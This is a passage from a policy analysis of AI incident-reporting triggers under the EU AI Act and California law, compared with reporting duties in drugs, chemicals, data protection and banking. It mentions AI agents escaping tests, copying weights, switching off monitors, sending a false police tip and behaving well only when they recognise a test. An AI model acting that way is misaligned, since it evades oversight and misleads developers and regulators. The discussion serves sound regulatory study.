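The EU's incident reporting deadlines, like California's, start only when the company learns what happened, which here means learning that its model was involved. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to another computer, even if nobody is injured. If the duty applies to a model under test, the Hugging Face break-in fits this category much better than it fits California's definition.

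Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a provider can show compliance through the Code or by "alternative adequate means". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta declined. Meta still has to report serious incidents under the Act, but the Code's deadlines don't bind it.

### Who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The Act sets no level of acceptable risk. Under the Code, the company writes its own criteria into its framework and uses them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must fix the problem before it continues developing, releasing or using the model, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.

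The company's report to the AI Office must also justify its decision that the risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office gets the report without the redactions that companies make for the public. Under the Act, the Commission can then examine the model and order the company to add safeguards or withdraw it, even if the company has judged the risk acceptable.

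Once a model is on the market, the company must update its report to the AI Office if it has good reason to think its justification for calling the risks acceptable no longer holds. This comes closer to a residual-risk trigger than anything in the companies' own frameworks. Companies have no equivalent duty to report an unacceptable risk before release. The report is due when the model goes on the market, so a company that shelves a model because it can't make it safe enough has no report to send.

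OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows a gap in these duties. The AI Office might already know about such a model from the notice about its training compute, and could ask what happened to it. But a version made by further training an older model may not need its own notice, and a notice about compute doesn't include an assessment of whether the model is safe.

### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

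The Act gives providers much more freedom over AI systems built for particular uses. Systems used in the sensitive areas it lists, such as hiring, credit and education, normally count as high-risk and must meet strict requirements. Article 6 lets a provider exempt its own system if it decides that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

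A hiring tool that converts every CV to the same layout probably qualifies for the exception. One that builds a profile of each applicant and ranks them does not, because the Act always treats profiling people in these areas as high-risk. A tool that highlights "relevant experience" for a recruiter is harder to classify. The company selling it makes the first decision, and would have to pay for compliance if it classified the tool as high-risk.

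Registration in a public EU database was meant to expose these decisions. The Commission proposed abolishing it for systems that providers had exempted, but the Council and Parliament both restored it in their versions, according to A&O Shearman. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, kept the duty but dropped two items from the required entry: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and a list of the countries where it is available. The provider still has to identify which exception it relies on, so an entry could show that the CV tool performs a "narrow procedural task" without explaining why the company thinks so.

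The provider must still write down its full assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for it. A regulator could therefore use the database to check a random sample of these decisions. However, a company only registers if it accepts that its product falls within a listed area. If it decides that the CV tool has nothing to do with hiring decisions, the tool will not appear in the database.

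Nobody can run this check yet. Providers don't have these exemptions to register, because the same regulation postponed Article 6 for the listed areas from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

### The Commission's new powers

According to Tech Policy Press, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers for breaking them, including by failing to notify, until August 2, 2026.

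The maximum fine, which also applies to misleading answers, is now 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, that is €600 million, far above California's limit of $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's power to inspect models may prove more useful. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand a model's weights and source code, and the same access as the provider's employees. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do. In urgent cases where serious damage is imminent, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A company that refuses the Commission risks a fine, whereas METR and Apollo Research have had to negotiate their access with Anthropic and OpenAI.

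The Commission still needs people who can use that access. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, though it may rule out some of the people who know the models best.

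Providers' compliance with the notification duty is harder to judge. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, which would let outsiders look for missing models. The Commission does not have to publish how many notices it has received, how many were late or how many providers claimed an exception.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first known use of its powers concerned the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered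 security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

A Commission official reportedly told journalists on July 31 that both companies had informed it of their incidents before the public knew. If so, the companies did escalate, at least by making contact. The later requests suggest that officials couldn't judge from what the companies sent how well the models had been contained.

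On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations based in the EU.

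### Whether the research exemption covers testing

Any case may depend on whether the Act applies to tests inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because both companies' agents broke out during tests.

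Bloomberg's sources replied that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text partly supports this. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The preamble exempts some models that companies use only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act.

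The duty to notify can begin before training is finished, which also suggests that the Act applies to a model before its release. The exemption is weaker for a model that is already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, had been available since October 2025, so Anthropic could hardly call it a prototype.

The lawyers still have a serious argument about models that nobody outside the company has used. A preamble can help a court interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the exemption expressly mentions testing. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, and a test from which a model escapes by accident doesn't obviously qualify. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could learn from a compute notice that a large model was in training and still have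 no right to a report if the model escaped during a test.

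## Why some triggers worked better than others

The table compares the main triggers. Penalties are legal maximums unless marked otherwise.

| Trigger | Kind | Who judges | Independent check | Cost of escalating | Penalty for not escalating | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining risk in data processing (GDPR) | residual-risk | the organization | almost none | weeks of delay, possible ban | €10 million or 2% of turnover | 13 consultations in Sweden in 2025 |
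| Data breaches (GDPR) | event | the organization | customers, suppliers, attackers | a form, possible investigation | the same | 12,276 reports in Sweden in 2025 |
| Harm from US drugs and devices on sale | event | the company | patients, doctors, inspectors | a form | loss of approval (drugs) | 90% of drug reports and 71% of device reports on time |
| Harm in US cancer trials | event, if the drug may be the cause | the sponsor | trial doctors, hospital records | a form | legal liability | 14% of sampled reports informative |
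| Clearing habitat in Australia | significance | the landholder | satellite images, seldom used | surveys, months of delay | rarely any before the 2025 reforms | over 93% of cleared potential habitat not referred |
| US chemical studies | significance | the company | almost none | about 50 hours of work | about $1.3 million per violation (DuPont's settlement) | 10,500 old studies sent in under an amnesty |
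| Growth of altered bat viruses | measured | the researchers | laboratory records, never obtained | halting the experiments | loss of federal funding | one case, still disputed |
| Enhanced pathogens | significance | the funding agency | none | delay, extra conditions | none known | 3 proposals reviewed in almost five years |
| AI companies' own thresholds | varies by company | the company | invited assessors | delayed or canceled release | $1 million in California for breaking a published framework | no count of notices to governments |
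| AI incidents in California | event | the developer | victims, journalists | publicity, investigation | $1 million per violation | no public count |
| Large AI models in the EU | measured | the developer, by a published method | outside estimates of computing | further duties | 3% of turnover or €15 million | no public count |

### Which differences the evidence supports

In most of these fields, somebody eventually looked for missing reports and found them. A routine inspection turned up Roche's unread reports, an amnesty brought in thousands of chemical studies, and satellite images showed millions of hectares of clearing that nobody had referred. People tend to look where they already suspect a problem, so these cases can't be used to estimate an average rate of under-reporting, but they show how much can go unnoticed.

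It is harder to show that outside scrutiny makes firms report. Drug companies report most of the side effects they hear about, and patients and doctors know about those side effects too. But drug companies also have a fixed deadline and a form that is easy to fill in, and under the rule a report does not count as an admission. An organization deciding whether to consult a data protection regulator has almost none of these advantages. Any of them could explain part of the difference in reporting.

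Reporting a toxicity study is easy and doesn't stop sales, yet chemical companies had held back more than a quarter of what they should have sent, even on assumptions that favor them. So easy reporting isn't enough when outsiders can't see the evidence. In Australia, anyone with satellite images could see the evidence, but the government relied mostly on tip-offs, and farmers seldom referred their plans to it. Checks probably have to be used regularly before they change what people do.

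The size of the fine explains less than one might expect. The GDPR sets the same maximum fine for failing to report a breach as for failing to consult the regulator about a project that can't be made safe. Organizations report breaches far more often, though breaches are also far more common than such projects. Discretion over what to report doesn't always lead to underreporting either. Sponsors of cancer trials, for example, had wide discretion and reported far too much.

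Measured triggers have the least evidence behind them. The virus limit ended in a dispute about what to measure, and nobody outside the European Commission knows how many compute notices it has received. The main argument for measured triggers is that an outsider with the records can redo the calculation.

### When reporting pays

Suppose an AI company that cares only about money discovers that its new model has crossed a reporting threshold. If it tells the government, it expects a delay that will cost c. If it keeps quiet, the government may find out anyway, with probability q, and impose a penalty F. The company does better to report only if

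c < q × F

Suppose the delay would cost $50 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty can't exceed $1 million even if discovery is certain. If the fine is instead 3 percent of turnover, F is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, and reporting pays once q is above 50/600, or 8.3 percent.

This assumes that a company that gets caught avoids the delay. If getting caught leads to the same delay as reporting, keeping quiet costs q × (F + c) on average. Reporting is then cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 7.7 percent with the larger fine, or above 98 percent with California's $1 million fine, which still adds almost no incentive to report.

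Lawmakers can also reduce c. If a confidential notice cost $200,000 in staff time and didn't hold up the release, even a $1 million fine would be enough once the chance of discovery passed 20 percent.

Paperwork may be a small part of c, the cost of reporting. A chemical notice takes 50 hours, or $5,000 at $100 an hour. If that were the whole cost, a company facing the $1.3 million per violation that DuPont paid should report whenever it sees more than a 0.4 percent chance of being found out. Yet companies withheld thousands of studies before 1991. Penalties may have looked smaller then, but companies probably also feared lawsuits from exposed workers and the loss of customers, which are part of c too.

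The model leaves out several reasons a company might report a problem. A reputation for hiding things can hurt it more than a fine, and a jury may punish a company that knew of a danger and kept quiet. Staff may resign or talk to reporters. Some executives will report because they think it's right, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when no law required it to. The model also leaves out reasons a company might not report. The manager who decides may lose a bonus if the release is delayed, while the shareholders would pay the fine. And a company can't decide whether to report a problem it hasn't noticed, which was the case at Roche.

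### What a lack of reports means

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models are past a dangerous threshold, and that companies report 90 of those to the regulator and no others. Of the 910 unreported models, 10 are dangerous. An unreported model therefore has a 1.1 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 percent for all new models.

If companies escalate only 10 of the 100 dangerous models, the regulator receives no report on the other 990 models, 90 of which are dangerous. An unreported model then has a 9.1 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 10 percent for all models, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the lack of a report.

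A regulator could find out which of these situations it is in by examining some of the unreported models. If it picked 50 at random and could always recognize a dangerous one, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding none in the bad case and about a 58 percent chance in the good one. Ten models wouldn't be enough, because even in the bad case it would find no dangerous models 39 percent of the time.

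### Why banks reported too much

US banks must tell the government about suspicious transactions. Takáts (2006) used these reports in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* to explain how penalties can produce too many reports. In his model, the bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an imperfect signal about whether it is money laundering. The government can't see the signal, only whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report, but it doesn't fine the bank for a needless report, so the bank loses only the effort of filing it.

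Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and has a signal that is right 90 percent of the time. The signal flags 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the legal ones. If the bank reports only those 180, half the reports are genuine, and investigators have 180 transfers to check instead of 1,000. An unflagged transfer still has about a 1.2 percent chance of being laundering.

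Suppose a report costs $100 to file, and the government would prove 5 percent of unreported laundering cases. If the fine is $100,000, the bank's expected penalty for not reporting an unflagged transfer is about $61, which is less than the cost of filing, so it doesn't report the transfer. If the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is about $610, so the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. Only one in ten reported transfers then involves laundering, the same rate investigators would have assumed without any reports.

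The bank and the AI company both compare c with q × F. The AI company may not report a model that is probably dangerous, because its c is large, while the bank reports transfers that are almost certainly innocent, because its c is tiny. Cancer trial sponsors also have a tiny c, so they over-report too.

The US figures fit the theory. Takáts found that banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Fines also rose steeply, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons. For example, investigators may have moved to different work after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts called the evidence scattered and offered three remedies as suggestions: lower fines, a fee for each report, and a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record.

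Applying Takáts's argument for lower fines to AI companies would be risky. He thought lower fines suited banks because banks are "honest informants" about their customers' crimes, but an AI company has to inform on itself. His result also depends on reports containing very little information. An AI developer can send test results with its notice, so officials who received both serious and precautionary reports could tell them apart.

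Inspections may avoid the problem. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected Italian banks with changes at other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports afterward, especially if the authorities had followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is better evidence that checking raises reporting than any comparison between drugs and data protection, because the banks were all in the same business under the same law.

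### When self-policing goes with real compliance

An authority may be tempted to inspect a company less after it reports itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that disclose their own violations and commit to policing themselves. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that these companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that the leniency seemed warranted.

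On average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But an earlier version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with a history of violations. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every volunteer would therefore have relaxed it for some that hadn't improved.

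Short also studied hundreds of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to learn what makes companies keep such promises. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports her conclusion that watching companies works better than warning them. These studies cover companies that came forward voluntarily, which may differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't fully measure. Still, the finding is consistent with what happened at the Italian banks. It also suggests that an AI company's past disclosures, however candid, are a reason to trust it somewhat more but not to stop checking.

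### Triggers that leave less to the company's judgment

People can avoid a measured trigger by staying below its threshold. US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and money launderers responded by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the government therefore required banks to report anything suspicious as well, and left "suspicious" vague so that nobody could plan around it. The EU's AI Act likewise supplements its compute threshold with a judgment about capabilities.

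The main objection to compute thresholds is that they go out of date. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at about 16 months. At that rate, four years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could match it with about 1.25 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would fix this, but would also cover more and more developers of ordinary models. The experts who advised California in 2025 still thought compute might be the "most attractive option" for deciding which models to cover, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

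Event triggers have the best record in the table. Their weakness for AI is that they fire after the event, so a law triggered by deaths can't help prevent the first ones. A duty to report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, would give officials earlier warning. The irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May 2026 might have counted as a near miss.

California is moving in this direction. In September, Governor Newsom asked in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The state's November recommendations include broader incident reporting, which the legislature would have to pass.

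Near misses are hard to define. An agent that opens a file it wasn't supposed to read has technically escaped control, and a large developer may run agents millions of times a day. Too narrow a definition would miss the next warning, but one that is too broad could leave a state office in the same position as the FDA's cancer reviewers. The experts' 2025 report identified in advance the difficulty of defining such events and the need for enough staff to monitor the reports. A workable rule might name a few observable acts, such as reaching the internet from a test meant to be offline or switching off a monitor.

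A report is also much less useful if the evidence has been lost. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep particular evidence. The dispute over the bat virus lasted as long as it did because neither side had the laboratory's notebooks. AI developers can preserve evidence more easily because their systems can record everything an agent does, but they would have to pay for storage and search, and the records may contain customers' private data.

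### Reports and tests on a fixed schedule

When reports are due on a fixed schedule, as with California's quarterly summaries of internal risk, developers don't have to decide whether to report. Reason Foundation objects that companies will write them as a formality, even when nothing has changed, and that the volume of paperwork will hide the real risks. The worry about the contents is fair, but the volume is less of a problem, because five developers would send 20 summaries a year, which one person could read. Officials could also ask for the same few figures each time, such as the number of times an agent got past a restriction, to make changes easier to notice.

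Companies would still write these reports themselves, so somebody has to check them. In a critique of SB 53, ARI argues that the law has no systematic way to do this and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two auditing laws California passed in 2026 don't change that, because one creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, the other creates a registry of auditors starting in 2029, and neither requires a developer to submit to an audit (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Illinois does require an independent audit every year.

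Under California's November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards that every AI company must follow, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). Newsom's September order had also asked whether large developers should have to host verifiers on site for periodic audits. Those verifiers wouldn't need a company's invitation, unlike the assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

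The usual objection to outside testing is that too few people are both skilled and independent. The field is small, and the same experts advise governments, evaluate models and work for developers. For example, *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, had contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. That doesn't discredit their work, but a mandatory scheme would need many more experts, and rules about where they can work next.

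### Whistleblowers and amnesties

Employees are sometimes the only other people who know that a company should have escalated. SB 53 protects only those in certain safety roles, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments also weakened the safeguards. An engineer who maintains the computers a model runs on could be the first to see it do something alarming, but might not be covered.

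Broader whistleblower protection would lead to more mistaken reports, since an employee usually sees only part of the evidence. It could also expose trade secrets. A confidential channel to an office with technical staff would reduce both problems. But it wouldn't help when the whole safety team sincerely believes the company's conclusion, which is probably the more common reason a dangerous model goes unreported.

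An amnesty is aimed at companies that already have something to hide. The economic argument for one comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which added self-reporting to a standard model of law enforcement. People who report themselves pay a guaranteed penalty to avoid the risk of a larger one, and the authority saves the cost of finding them.

In the earlier example, suppose the AI company puts the chance of discovery at 10 percent. Keeping quiet would then cost it $60 million on average, while reporting would cost $50 million. So a government could charge the company up to $10 million for reporting late, and the company would still be willing to report.

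The chemical amnesty showed that such an offer can work on a large scale, though it probably drew in many doubtful cases too. A bigger problem is that companies may wait if they expect another amnesty, so the authority has to convince them that it won't repeat the offer and will enforce penalties afterward. For AI, an amnesty for past losses of control might show how common they were before a stricter rule took effect. It would do little about a model that is dangerous now, unless the company also had to fix it.

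### A regulator able to respond

California's office of emergency services can receive reports, but SB 53 gives it few ways to act on them. ARI notes that if a company identified a substantial risk of catastrophe from a model already in use, the law wouldn't require it to reduce that risk. The November recommendations would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build more capable AI.

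But these powers raise the cost of reporting. A company that expects a notice to end in a shutdown has much more to lose by reporting than one that expects a phone call. In the model above, c could rise from $50 million to several billion, and a 3 percent fine wouldn't outweigh that even if discovery were certain.

The state could promise that an early notice won't by itself bring a penalty, and reserve shutdowns for dangers that it would have to stop however it learned of them. Companies might not believe the promise at first. It would also have to be narrow, because a company shouldn't be able to gain immunity for a reckless test by reporting it. Leaving the regulator powerless would be a poor alternative, since many reports in the other fields had little effect.

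Officials also need time and staff. The EPA had a backlog of more than 3,000 chemical notices, and NIH took almost two years to ask for a missing report. AI could help sort incoming reports, but officials would then rely partly on AI companies' products to police those same companies.

### Few firms, fast change and weak measurement

The Carnegie report calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the state's 2025 expert report. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it. Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports provide evidence for better rules later. They also think California needs stronger outside evaluation and must decide how to sort incident reports by urgency. So far, the system for company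 disclosure is much better developed than the system for checking what companies disclose.

The record in other fields applies to AI only with some adjustment, partly because AI has far fewer companies to regulate. Australia's regulator has to watch tens of thousands of farms, while SB 53's main duties covered five developers when it became law. This makes sampling less useful, since five companies may take years to produce the 50 unreported models in the earlier example. But officials wouldn't need a sample if they could examine every major model. With so few firms, officials can also get to know each one well, which helps them notice when something is missing but may make them reluctant to offend the firm.

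AI changes faster than the rules can. Drug regulators could keep a 15-day deadline for decades because what counts as a death doesn't change. A capability threshold may be obsolete within months, and Anthropic has redefined one of its own twice. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its key definitions by regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in the final version a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of lawmakers agree to an earlier start. A regulator with the power to change definitions could move faster, but companies would be less certain what they had to report, and a hostile administration could weaken the definitions just as quickly.

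The most serious difference between frontier AI and the other fields is weak measurement. Inspectors could read Roche's files and see which described a death, and researchers could measure a cleared paddock from space. Nobody has an equally dependable test of whether a model could help a novice build a weapon, or would deceive its developer if it thought it wasn't being watched. An outside tester with full access can confirm what the company measured and when it knew the results. But if the model behaves well because it recognizes the test, both will get the wrong answer.
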